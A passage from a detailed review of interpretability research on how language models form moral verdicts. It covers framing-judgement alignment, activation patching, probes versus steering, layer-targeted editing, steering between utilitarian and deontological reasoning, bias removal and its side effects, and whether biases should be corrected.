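The alignment cosine compares two directions. The framing direction at a layer is the average activation for the sympathetic stories minus the average for the condemning ones, both at the last position of the prompt. The judgement direction comes from the readout, which holds one vector for each possible next token. Apart from some rescaling, a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. Subtracting the vector for "No" from the vector for "Yes" therefore gives the direction that raises the logit gap. The alignment cosine is

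ρ = cos(framing direction, judgement direction).

At layer 25 of 34, the cosine is 0.31 in the finetuned model, an angle of about 72 degrees, and 0.04 in the base model, an angle of about 88 degrees. If the framing moved the activations by 10 units in both models, the movement towards "Yes" would be 3.1 units in the finetuned model and 0.4 in the base model. The rest of the movement would be at right angles to the readout direction for these two words, so it would not affect that readout.

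The alignment is clear in the finetuned model and close to chance in the base model. The paper emphasises that the finetuned cosine is 8.4 times the base one, but this ratio means little because the base value is hardly different from chance. Two random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of around 0.02, positive or negative.

The cosine also adds less to the behavioural result than it seems to, because at the last layer the average shift is, apart from the rescaling, the dot product of the framing and judgement directions. A model whose verdict doesn't shift must therefore have a cosine near zero at that layer.

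Framing can affect the verdict even when the cosine in earlier layers is near zero. In the finetuned model, the cosine stays below 0.05 up to layer 22, about as low as in the base model, yet changing the activations at layer 20 has a large effect on the verdict. Later layers evidently turn the information towards the judgement direction. The base model's flat curve is consistent with framing having no effect on the verdict, but it can't establish this.

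### Following the framing through the finetuned model

When Konrad and colleagues patched the last position at layer 20, condemning activations recovered 0.885 of the gap and sympathetic ones recovered 0.521. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's tendency to condemn. The abstract versions, which are meant to be neutral, average −8, so a condemning patch pushes the model the way it already leans.

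These averages cover the 83 dilemmas with a gap of at least 2 logits. Raising the minimum to 4 leaves 65 dilemmas and lowers recovery to 0.787 and 0.234. If the figures are plain averages, recovery in the 18 excluded dilemmas averaged about 1.24 and 1.56, more than the whole gap, so the stricter figures are probably more trustworthy. They still show that condemning information at layer 20 largely determines the verdict, but sympathetic information restores less than a quarter of the gap.

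One reason may be that the patch doesn't change the story's own tokens, so attention heads in later layers can still retrieve condemning details from them.

The heads whose outputs differed most between sympathetic and condemning stories along the judgement direction were in later layers, 23 and 24. The researchers took the ten heads that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" for sympathetic stories and replaced each head's output with its average. This reduced the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers changed the shift by only +0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95 across ten draws.

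Ten other heads counteracted the framing, and averaging their outputs raised the shift to 14.65. Averaging both sets gave a shift of 7.51, exactly as expected from adding the two separate effects. The researchers chose and tested the heads on the same hundred dilemmas, so 59% may be somewhat too high, but the difference from random heads is too large for this overlap to explain.

In a third test, the researchers removed whole directions from the activations. They took the difference between each dilemma's sympathetic and condemning activations and found the four directions along which these differences varied most. The table gives the share of the shift that disappeared when they removed different sets of directions.

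| Directions removed | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgement direction | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| The four framing directions | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| The four framing directions, without their judgement part | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Four random directions (largest of 20 results) | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

At layer 20, the verdict depends on the framing directions but hardly on the judgement direction. By layer 28, removing the judgement direction alone eliminates most of the shift. This change is consistent with heads at layers 23 and 24 moving information from the framing directions to the judgement direction, and it is the paper's best evidence for a pathway between them.

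The random directions are a weak control, however. Four random directions out of 2,560 contain only 0.16% of the variance on average, so removing them would rarely have much effect. A fairer control would remove four directions along which the activations vary a lot for reasons other than framing, such as which series the story comes from.

### Why steering recovered so little

An earlier study described on Konrad's website, *Shingeki no Features*, used forty of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas with Gemma 3 4B. Steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the gap between the verdicts. This seems to conflict with the findings that patches recover up to 0.885 and that four directions account for nearly the whole shift.

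The tests measure different things, though. Patching gives the model the activation from the other version of the same dilemma, including everything particular to that story, while steering adds the same average vector to every story. If sympathy for Hodor moves the activations along one direction and sympathy for a soldier moves them along another, the average may suit neither story, but a space of four directions can contain both. Removing directions also tests whether they are necessary, while steering tests whether adding one of them is enough.

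The low figure therefore doesn't refute the pathway, but it is evidence against the idea that the model has a single direction for moral framing. The earlier study also concluded that the causal mechanism is distributed, so it is too simple to say that finetuning rotates one framing direction towards the verdict.

### Moral framing or any evaluation

Konrad and colleagues argue that the pathway responds only to moral content. As a control, they wrote thirty pairs of positive and negative descriptions of things like food, music and weather. At layer 25, the alignment cosine for these pairs was 0.022, one fourteenth of the cosine for moral content.

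But the researchers had picked layer 25 because the moral cosine peaks there. The cosine for the descriptions peaks at layer 32, at 0.140. When each is measured at its own peak, moral framing is only about twice as strongly aligned as the descriptions. The researchers also added the question "Are these actions justified?" to the descriptions and got a cosine of −0.007, which rules out the question alone as the cause. However, the question makes no sense for a description of soup, so there was no verdict for the description to influence.

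A better control would use a judgement that makes sense but isn't moral. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested seven matched pairs of short phrases that differ by a moral or some other standard. "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground" differ morally, while "Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it" and "Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it" differ in care with evidence. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose checked which standard each pair involved.

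For each model, Liga and colleagues calculated what share of all the attention heads' effects came from ten heads they had already found to affect moral answers in other phrases. The share for moral pairs divided by the share for other norms averaged 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in just "is". The ten heads were therefore about as important for judging prudence, manners, taste and evidence as for judging morality. Gemma-3-4B was not among these models, but the result makes it doubtful that its ten heads are specifically moral.

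The ten heads may even write any yes-or-no answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* used a control to distinguish such general heads from more specific ones. In one run, the finetuned Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer because the user suggested a wrong one. In another, it changed the letter of its answer because the researchers had swapped the labels of two options. Heads before layer 17 mattered only in the first run, while later heads mattered in both. A similar test in Gemma would use factual questions to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". If the ten heads matter equally there, they write yes-or-no answers in general, and the processing specific to moral framing must happen earlier in the model.

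In the finetuned Gemma, the framing direction's cosine peaks at 0.31 for "Yes" and "No", but only at 0.09 for "right" and "wrong" and 0.07 for "justified" and "unjustified". Pairs such as "cat" and "dog" reach up to 0.05. These numbers fit a pathway that ends mainly in the words the question asks for at least as well as they fit the researchers' conclusion that it ends in a general space of evaluation.

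Asking "Were these actions wrong?" would help show whether a sympathetic story changes the model's verdict or only makes it more likely to answer "Yes". If the verdict changes, the story should now push the model towards "No".

### Different framings, different facts

A shift in the verdict between two versions of a story is a bias only if the versions differ solely in ways that are irrelevant to the verdict. Many of these versions differ in more than tone. In the sympathetic story about Hodor, the "actions" are most obviously his own, but in the condemning one they are those of the family that used him. A reader could approve of his actions and condemn the family's without contradiction.

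In another dilemma, a man unleashes an army of giants on the world. In the sympathetic version, he explains that every nation has agreed to exterminate his people. A refugee boy, who is crushed by the giants and has never heard of that conflict, tells the condemning version. Judges who read only the first account have good reason to reach a different verdict from judges who read only the second.

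The dilemmas with negative shifts also show that the model's answers depend on what happens in the stories. In 17 of the hundred dilemmas, the sympathetic version made the finetuned model less likely to answer "Yes". In 15 of these, the sympathetic version is a wrongdoer's own account, such as that of someone who says "I will bear this sin" while killing most of humanity. Such accounts are apparently unpersuasive. Without those 15 dilemmas, the average shift rises to 15.22 and 98% of the shifts are positive.

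The researchers checked some simpler explanations. In ten dilemmas with matched style, length and emotional vocabulary, the average shift was still 10.78, and all ten shifts were positive. When they replaced names with labels such as "Civilian R" in the forty original *Attack on Titan* dilemmas, the shift fell from 8.96 to 6.19. Some of the effect may therefore depend on the model recognising the series, but most of it remained after the names were replaced.

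The probe could also be relying on these differences, either in words such as "hesitate" and "crushed" or in the tone of the writing, since it scored at least 0.85 at every layer of both models, including the earliest. In *Shingeki no Features*, accuracy peaked at 80% after corrections for writing style. That study had fewer dilemmas, so the comparison with 0.92 and 0.97 isn't exact, but it suggests that style accounts for some of the later accuracy.

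A classifier that uses only the words, like Reblitz-Richardson's, would show how much the activations add. One could also train the probe on *Attack on Titan* and test it on *Game of Thrones*. For now, the base model's result is best described as a detectable difference between two styles of story, which may or may not include a moral evaluation of the events.

### Whether the base model was answering

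A model that judged the stories at all should respond differently to Hodor's courage and to the people who left him behind, but the base model's preference between "Yes" and "No" hardly depended on the story. Its average shift was 0.04 logits, and its shifts on individual dilemmas were small too. Their standard deviation, inferred from the 95% interval, was about 0.64 logits, compared with roughly 14 in the finetuned model.

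This could mean that the base model understood the question but the framing didn't affect its verdict. It could also mean that the model wasn't answering the question, as with the base models' ratings of Bill and the gadget. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a related problem with causal questions, where models encode the direction of cause and effect but their yes/no outputs don't reflect it.

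The prompt format may also be a cause. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when prompted in chat format.

A loading error could also produce the three results that *Decoded but Unused* reports for the base model. The paper's appendix warns that one standard way of loading Gemma-3 silently fills the readout with random numbers, which makes the alignment cosine look like noise at every layer. A random readout would also make the Yes–No shift meaningless, but it wouldn't affect the probe, which doesn't use the readout. The researchers say they loaded every model in a way that avoids this problem, so it probably didn't happen. This would be easy to confirm by checking that the base model predicts ordinary text well and puts a reasonable share of its probability on "Yes" and "No".

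The most useful check would again be a set of easy cases, like the brick and the vase. For example, one could ask the base model whether a woman was justified in pulling a drowning child out of a river, and then whether she was justified in pushing him in. Unless the model's score is clearly higher for the rescue, the 0.04 is weak evidence about framing.

The paper's abstract goes further, stating that the framing "has no causal effect on its judgment" in the base model, but all the interventions were in the finetuned model. Patching between framings wouldn't help in the base model anyway, because its two verdicts are nearly the same, leaving no gap to recover.

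A better test would combine the two models, with layers 1 to 20 taken from the base model and the rest from the finetuned one. If the framing still shifts the verdict by about 12 logits, the base model's representation was good enough and only the later layers had to change. If the shift disappears, finetuning must also have changed something in the earlier layers. In the Knobe experiments, the bias nearly disappeared when the lower layers came from the base model, which doesn't fit well with the idea that finetuning only taught the upper layers to use an existing distinction.

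### Base models that do give moral verdicts

Only one matched pair supports the contrast between base and finetuned models. Konrad and colleagues also measured the shift in ten finetuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, including the one from that pair. The shift was clearly positive in all ten, from 3.60 in Llama-3.1-8B to 17.75 in Qwen2.5-32B, and the alignment cosine peaked above 0.20 in each. This is good evidence that finetuned models respond to the framing, but it doesn't show where the response comes from, because the other nine models were not compared with their base versions.

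The size of the cosine also predicted behaviour poorly. Llama's peak cosine was 0.25, close to Gemma-3-4B's 0.31, but its behaviour shifted less than a third as much.

Liga and colleagues' results are the main evidence against a general rule that base models don't use moral information. They had their models complete a sentence instead of answering a question. After a phrase and the word "is", they added up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "right" and "acceptable", and of 14 negative words. When the prompt contained no other text, these words got only 2% to 3% of the probability, but the models still leaned towards the positive words for the better phrase in 94% to 97% of the pairs of phrases.

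This also held when Liga and colleagues tested the models on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgement. When one acceptable and one unacceptable scenario were picked at random, every model scored the acceptable one higher at least 73% of the time. Half of these models were base models, including one Gemma model.

The base models also reached their verdicts in much the same way as the finetuned ones. The effect's distribution across heads correlated at 0.88 to 0.96 between the base and finetuned versions in six of the seven pairs, and at 0.78 in the seventh. Finetuning mostly changed the size of the effects, and in five pairs it made them smaller. If finetuning had created the connection between moral content and the verdict, we would expect it to have made them larger.

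This comparison puts the finetuned models at a disadvantage because they received plain text instead of their usual chat format. The phrases are also very short, and continuing "Mocking a crying child is" with "bad" is easier for a model than judging a 900-character story.

Both studies could be right if base models connect moral content to words like "wrong" but not to "No" after a question. Finetuning would then have taught Gemma to express an existing judgement as a yes/no answer. One could test this by giving the base Gemma the same hundred stories, ending each with "What they did was morally", and comparing the probabilities of "right" and "wrong". If the framing shifts these probabilities, the base model was already using it, but the effect didn't show up in the yes/no answers.

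The effect of finetuning may also depend on the model family. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, studied a direction for explaining by analogy in seven matched pairs of base and finetuned models. The direction existed in every base model. When steered along it, the base Gemma-2 models scored 1.4 to 1.9 out of 5 for their explanations, while their finetuned versions scored 3.5 to 3.9. The base Qwen2.5 models scored 2.6 to 3.1, close to their finetuned versions at 3.1 to 3.2.

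Xu attributes the difference to pretraining, because Qwen's developers included instruction data in it and Google's did not. But the scores depend on following the instruction as well as using an analogy, and the base Gemma-2 models barely followed instructions, so a low score might reflect only that failure. Still, a result from a single Gemma pair might not hold for Qwen.

In grammar, finetuning has produced the reverse pattern. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examined sentences in which a model has to work out who performs an action. In base models, patching had the most effect at the layer where probes worked best. In finetuned models, it had the most effect ten layers later. So base models can directly use what a probe finds, and finetuning can delay that use to later layers instead of starting it.

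### Why a probe can find what an average misses

The probe result appears to conflict with the study of the Knobe effect. Raimondi and colleagues found "uniformly minimal" differences between their base models' activations on harmful and helpful stories. They took this as a sign that the models were barely or not at all sensitive to whether the outcome was good or bad. But in the base Gemma-3-4B, a probe could detect the framing at every layer.

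The models and stories differed, but the two methods could give different results even on the same activations. Raimondi and colleagues compared averages one component at a time, without accounting for how much each one varies. A probe combines many components and can give more weight to the reliable ones.

A component's average might differ by 0.1 between the two groups of stories, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within each group. The averages are then five standard deviations apart, so a cut-off halfway between them would classify over 99% of stories correctly. Another component's averages might differ by 3, with a standard deviation of 20, so a halfway cut-off would be right only 53% of the time. A heatmap of raw differences would highlight the second component and show the first as blank.

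A signal can also be spread across so many components that none stands out. Suppose that all 2,560 components vary independently and that each differs between the groups by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each component alone would give 52% accuracy, but together they would put the groups √2560 × 0.1 = 5.1 standard deviations apart. A probe trained on a hundred stories of each kind would estimate the individual differences poorly but still classify about 93% of new stories correctly. With the 40 stories per group in the Knobe study, chance alone produces differences larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in most components.

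Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the general formula. If Δ is the difference of means, the best direction for a probe, under standard assumptions, is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ,

where Σ describes how the activations vary within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which stories of the same kind already differ a lot. The probe in *Decoded but Unused* did something similar in a simpler way, because the researchers first divided each component by its own spread.

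The scale of the activations also matters. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per component of about 0.01 in a finetuned Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a finetuned Gemma model. A raw difference of 0.1 would therefore be about one standard deviation in the Llama model but a negligible fraction of one in the Gemma model.

Small raw differences in a base model therefore don't show that the distinction is missing. Raimondi and colleagues' explanation of their result requires it to be there, since they suggest that finetuning amplified asymmetries that were "present but suppressed" in the base model. They cite the small differences as support, but the differences could be small whether the asymmetries were suppressed or absent. Training a probe on the base models' activations would at least show whether there was something to amplify.

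Accurate probes can also mislead. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes tend to find directions in which the activations vary very little. In Llama-2-7B, these probes predicted well, but changing the activations along their directions didn't affect the model's behaviour. Probes with a suitable penalty on large weights found directions that did affect it. Konrad and colleagues also used a penalty, but they didn't choose it by testing interventions.

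Even a good probe direction usually isn't the best direction for changing a model. Sadeghi and Becker compared the two for truthfulness and sentiment in three finetuned models, and in 59 of 60 comparisons the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing. A probe could therefore easily find the distinction between harmful and helpful stories in a base model even if that distinction barely shows in the averages and doesn't affect the answer.

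This also affects the alignment cosine, because the framing direction is a difference of means. In the example with 2,560 weak components, chance would account for about two thirds of the squared length of the measured direction, which would pull its cosine with the judgement direction towards zero. The 0.92 and the 0.04 in the base Gemma may therefore come from two different directions. To test whether the base model uses what the probe detects, researchers would have to change its activations along the probe's own direction and check whether this affects a verdict that the base model has been shown to be able to give.

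## Changing moral judgements at chosen layers

Raimondi and colleagues found the patch that removes the Knobe effect by trying every layer. Researchers often work more quickly by locating the layers that produce a behaviour and then editing those. This assumes that the layers that produce a behaviour are also the best ones to edit, which experiments on factual knowledge have cast doubt on.

### Finding a behaviour and changing it

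Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knows, of the kind "Paris is located in France". To locate a fact, they added noise to the vectors for its subject, restored the MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They then used ROME, a method for rewriting single facts, to change the weights of one MLP block so that the model would give a chosen false answer. The success of an edit is

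rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability),

where both probabilities are those of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 90% scores 0.88 / 0.98 = 0.90.

Edits at layer 6 did not work best for the facts located there, as they should have if knowing a fact's location helped. The correlation between location and edit success was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. Scores averaged over 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for location to explain. But they got the same result with other editing methods and other measures of success.

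Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer had nothing to do with the original answer, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose that layer 8 adds 3 to the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No", and layer 20 adds nothing. An editor can remove layer 8's contribution or change layer 20 so that it subtracts 5.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in models that fill in a text's words in any order. In one of them, LLaDA, the best layers for editing closely matched the layers where the facts seemed to be (a correlation of 0.98), but the paper concludes that the match depends on the model. The 0.98 also comes from comparing layers with each other, whereas the −0.13 comes from comparing facts at one layer. A layer can be good for both locating and editing facts on average even if location doesn't predict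 which facts are easy to edit there.

An edit can also fail when it targets the layers that determine the behaviour. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied sign errors in mathematics, where a model writes a minus instead of a plus but gets everything else right. In all five models they tested, the last quarter of the layers usually determined the sign. They then subtracted a "sign direction" from the residual stream, which corrected 13 of 14 new errors on integrals in Llama-3.3-70B but almost none in Phi-4. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contribute to the sign, and the wrong sign's logit is typically 17.8 higher than the correct one's. If those layers contributed equally, cancelling one layer's contribution would reduce that gap by only 1.2.

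The paper's title is a little too strong, though. "The last quarter" is a coarse location. When Agarwal and colleagues measured each layer's contribution separately, Phi-4's contributions were spread almost evenly across the late layers, while other models had a few clear peaks. A finer search did suggest that a single edit might fail.

Tests on other behaviours also suggest choosing the layer by trying the edit. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one measure to choose the layer for detecting a behaviour and another to choose the layers for steering it. It steers five neighbouring layers together because the effect is spread across them. In *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), location added little to forecasts of the effects of steering, but the response to weak steering predicted the effect of stronger steering well.

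Huang and colleagues steered moral reasoning in Llama and Qwen at the layers where their probes worked best, using a vector meant to keep the models to one ethical theory. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they stayed with one theory. Steering increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen and eliminated it in Llama (from 1.3 to −0.2). The researchers compressed only the steered models, to save memory, so changes this small may not be due to the steering.

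### Steering between two ethical theories

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, tried to control whether a model reasons from utilitarianism or deontology. They gave three small chat models 495 everyday dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?". Each model had to give a verdict and then explain it in a sentence beginning with "From a" and the name of one of the two theories.

Their method, Convergent-Divergent Routing, looks for layers where both theories involve the same attention heads but different neurons in the MLP block:

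1. Train a probe on the output of every attention head to predict moral labels from the ETHICS benchmark, once for each theory, and keep the heads that predict them well.
2. In each MLP block, pick the neurons whose input weights best match the readout's vector for "deontology", and do the same for "utilitarianism".
3. Call a layer a branch point if the theories share at least one head there but have different sets of neurons.

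To push the model towards utilitarianism, the researchers calculate the values that the purely deontological neurons at each branch point would take if the shared heads were switched off, and set the neurons to those values. These values still reflect input from the remaining heads, and all other neurons keep their normal values. The table shows how likely the models were to name utilitarianism rather than deontology.

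| Model | Unedited | Pushed towards utilitarianism | Pushed towards deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58% | 89% | 16% |

The edit worked in both directions in Llama and Yi. In Vicuna, the push towards utilitarianism had the opposite effect, making the model 20 points less utilitarian, although Yuan and colleagues call this a milder response.

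The edit is also more widespread than the term "branch point" suggests. Llama has branch points in 25 of its 32 layers, partly because the researchers counted a layer as a branch point if the two sets of neurons differed at all. In an average layer of Llama, about a fifth of the neurons belong only to utilitarianism and another fifth only to deontology.

A second method sets the strength. The researchers run the model with each theory suppressed in turn and find two directions, u and d, along which the activations vary much more in one condition than in the other. With a = d − u, they then change the residual stream h at each branch point by

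change = a × (log(D/U) − a · h) / |a|²,

where U and D are the desired shares of utilitarianism and deontology. Suppose the target is 80% utilitarian, a · h is 0.5 and |a|² is 2. The logarithm of 0.2/0.8 is −1.39, so the change is a × (−1.39 − 0.5)/2 = −0.94a, which brings a · h to −1.39. This is the smallest change that reaches the target value. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the activation already is.

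In Llama, the percentage set inside the network closely matched the percentage in the answers, though nothing guarantees this. Over eleven targets from 0% to 100%, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 4.7 in Vicuna and 8.6 in Yi. Vicuna first needed the cruder edit to push it to the correct side of 50%. Stating the desired weights in Llama's prompt gave an average error of 15.1 points. Editing only the best single layer gave an average error of 10.3 points, so spreading the change over many layers worked much better.

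### What counts as a changed judgement

Yuan and colleagues chose neurons by how closely they matched the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism", then measured the probability of those same words. Editing the neurons could therefore have changed which word the model used to label its explanation while leaving the explanation the same.

Human annotators thought the explanation fitted the named theory in 81 of 100 answers from Llama and 85 of 100 from Vicuna. The researchers also asked Llama whether rights or overall welfare should take priority, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. When the target was 70% utilitarian, Llama chose welfare 73% of the time, and the results for the other targets were similarly close. This second test is more convincing because the model never has to name a theory.

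Neither check shows whether the model's verdicts on the dilemmas change. The model gives its verdict before naming a theory, and the main measures don't take the verdict into account. Utilitarians and deontologists agree about many everyday cases, so a model could name a different theory and still give the same verdicts. Someone trying to remove a moral bias would care mainly about the verdicts.

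Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, measured the judgement more directly. They wrote 284 pairs of prompts such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally" for the finetuned Llama-3-8B. Their measure is the logit margin,

m = logit of permissive words − logit of restrictive words,

where the permissive words include "acceptable" and the restrictive ones include "wrong". For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's MLP output at the last token from the other's, and added the resulting vector at the last token while the model ran. A success is a change in m in the expected direction that is larger than 0.078. They chose this threshold because 95% of the changes were smaller than that when they steered the model on neutral prompts such as "The weather today is".

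When Liga and Yu steered ten MLP blocks spread from the first layer to the last, 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1%) passed the threshold. The model already preferred the permissive words for 253 of the prompts, and steering raised this to 278. They also picked the best of six steering strengths on these same pairs, so 20.1% is probably somewhat too high.

They then changed only a few neurons in layers 28 and 31 (the model's last layer). They report that changing five neurons "flips" 100% of the pairs, and that reversing the change reverses the effect. But they count a pair as flipped whenever the margin moves by more than 0.039. A change that small could raise the probability of "acceptable" from 70% to 70.8% and leave the model's answer the same. The researchers had also tested each neuron beforehand and pushed it in whichever direction raised the margin, so any neuron with a noticeable effect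 on these words was likely to produce flips. They leave comparisons with random directions to future work.

The last layer's output goes almost straight to the readout, so a change there can make the word "acceptable" more likely even if those neurons play no role in judging lies. Steering also left the text of all 852 neutral outputs unchanged, but a shift of a few hundredths of a logit would rarely change any text, moral or not.

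### Effects on other abilities

Yuan and colleagues tested their edited models on arithmetic problems, trivia questions and translation between French and English. Performance hardly changed at most settings but dropped noticeably in Vicuna and Yi when the target was close to pure deontology. The calibrated models also took 15% to 52% longer to produce each token. When the researchers used the cruder edit to push Yi towards utilitarianism, 15% of its answers didn't follow the required format.

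Testing moral judgement in general would also be useful. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, six OpenAI models reasoned step by step about 100 moral scenarios. They agreed with the benchmark's answers 60.8% of the time when they could combine ethical theories, but only 53.4% when the prompt restricted them to one. Prompting a model differs from editing its activations, but a model confined to utilitarianism by an edit might also judge worse while still translating French as well as before.

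The clearest evidence of side effects comes from research on social bias. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) had GPT-2 and Llama-2 complete sentences such as "Afghan people are so". They estimated how much each connection between two parts of the network contributed to the bias. Then they replaced the activations in only the most important connections with activations from a more neutral prompt, "Emirati people are so". They retested the models on judging whether sentences are grammatical and on finding names in a text.

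| Model and prompt | Bias | Grammar | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, "Afghan people are so" | −36% | −23% | −20% |
| GPT-2 Large, same prompt | +9% | −3% | −6% |
| GPT-2 Large, "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −71% | −5% | −3% |
| Llama-2, "Afghan people are so" | −9% | −2% | 0% |
| Llama-2, "As expected, Afghan people are so" | −35% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2, "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" | −29% | −6% | −6% |

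Chandna and colleagues found that silencing the connections that carry bias greatly weakened GPT-2 Small's other abilities, but cut Llama-2's bias on one prompt by a third with almost no other loss. They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between removing bias and keeping other abilities, though their results are more mixed. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen connections would show how much of the damage is specific to the ones that carry bias.

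The bigger problem for anyone editing the model is that the important connections changed. Most were different when "As expected" was added before the sentence or when the type of bias was different. Some also changed after finetuning on Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with nationality. A developer would therefore have to find the connections again after every update, and an edit that works on the test sentences may miss the same bias in other wording. The connections were also spread over many layers. In Llama-2, they were mostly in 14 of the 32 layers (0 to 11, 30 and 31).

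### Patches, vectors and new weights

The patch that removes the Knobe effect puts a base model's activations into a finetuned model. *How post training shapes legal representations*, a LessWrong forum post, tried the reverse with legal reasoning. It gave models the facts of landmark US Supreme Court cases and asked how the court should rule and which of five principles, such as free expression and due process, should guide the decision. Regressions on the activations of most finetuned models could predict how much each principle mattered in the court's real opinions, but regressions on base models' activations could not do so reliably.

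The author then took the layers where this worked best and copied their activations from the finetuned models into the base models. Gemma-2 27B was the only base model that then wrote the kind of opinion its finetuned version writes. The patched Qwen-2.5 7B named the expected principles in 10 of 12 cases, but its finetuned version did so in only 7, so the patch didn't simply transfer the finetuned behaviour. The other patched models mostly produced incoherent text, including spam.

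One successful model and 12 cases are too few to show that the method needs a large model. The failures would also be expected if the finetuned activations only have their effect when later layers are finetuned too, as Zhou found in other matched pairs. Even in Gemma, where the method succeeded, the patch may have transferred the ability to follow instructions rather than any legal knowledge, because the prompt lists the five principles and asks the model to use them.

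Steering Gemma-2 27B was also erratic. Steering toward a principle with a vector a tenth as long as the residual stream vector introduced the principle in 11 of 25 cases but made it less prominent in 4. Steering away from a principle removed it in 5 cases and made it more prominent in 7. When the steering vector was half as long as the residual stream vector, the model produced gibberish in several languages.

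Cross-model patching normally needs both models in memory at run time. Two models with 8 billion parameters each, stored at two bytes per parameter, take 32 gigabytes instead of the 16 needed for one. Model stitching is the exception, because one could save the base model's lower layers and the finetuned model's upper layers as a single model. But this change would be permanent and would affect every prompt, including those unrelated to morality.

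Steering needs only one model, a direction and a strength, and an operator can switch it off or use it only for certain questions. The right strength varies between models and layers, and setting it too high ruins the text. Some methods need more than a fixed direction. Liga and Yu calculate a new direction for each pair of prompts. Chandna and colleagues need a neutral version of every input, which is easy to write for "Afghan people are so" but not for a user's long story about a family quarrel.

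Changing the weights adds no computation at run time, but the change can't be undone without the original weights. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, used ROME and a restricted form of finetuning, among other methods, to change how models act or judge in particular moral scenarios. Their stated goal is to change the answers to those scenarios and no others, but they also report that edits can shift a model's moral judgements broadly, towards either kindness or malice. They present this as a further use of the method, but it is a side effect for someone who wants to remove a single bias.

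Developers could also test a correction by steering and then train it into the weights. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tried this with AI agents that make mistakes in their tasks, changing only the layers that earlier tests had identified as causes. In Qwen, these were layers 24 to 31, and the correction worked in all three training runs. It reduced the paper's measure of how much human intervention the agents need by about 85%, without changing performance on a short test of general ability. The same procedure failed in Gemma, Nemo, OLMo-3 and Phi-4, though not always in the same way.

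### Whether to remove a bias

All these methods require a decision about what the model's judgement should be. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that researchers have mostly skipped this decision. They accept that developers should reduce social stereotypes, but question whether they should also reduce biases in reasoning.

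Their first argument is that such biases are often useful. People prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equally good. This is illogical, but mental shortcuts often lead to good enough decisions, and a doctor may have good reasons for choosing either wording. The argument is less persuasive for a model that gives advice, because the wording of a user's question is often accidental and shouldn't affect the answer.

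Their second argument is stronger. Removing a bias doesn't make a model neutral, because someone has to decide what replaces it. If a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead, a bias towards inaction makes it drive on. Removing that bias might make it turn, which isn't a neutral choice either.

This applies even to the yes–no bias, which hardly anyone would defend. If a model says "no" both to leaving the call for your roommate and to staying on it, a developer has to change one of the answers, and logic doesn't determine which.

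Omission bias is more controversial. Many people believe on reflection that killing is worse than letting die, so a developer who removed the bias entirely would be taking sides in an old moral dispute. Cheung and colleagues found the bias to be stronger in chat models than in people, so a developer could instead reduce it to the human level, though the average person's view isn't necessarily right.

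To correct the Knobe effect, a developer would have to decide whether to change the intentionality ratings for harmful side effects, for helpful ones or for both. Lowering the ratings for harm would imply that Bill hardly killed the babies intentionally, although he knew that his gadget would kill them. Patching in activations from the base model changes the ratings without anyone choosing the new ones, but it doesn't settle which ratings should change.

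There is still a good case for correcting some biases. People's biases differ, so their errors partly cancel out, but a popular model can push millions of users in the same direction. Dentella and colleagues note that people tend to trust automated advice too much, and they worry that users will mistake a corrected model for a neutral one. But that trust also makes an uncorrected bias more harmful.

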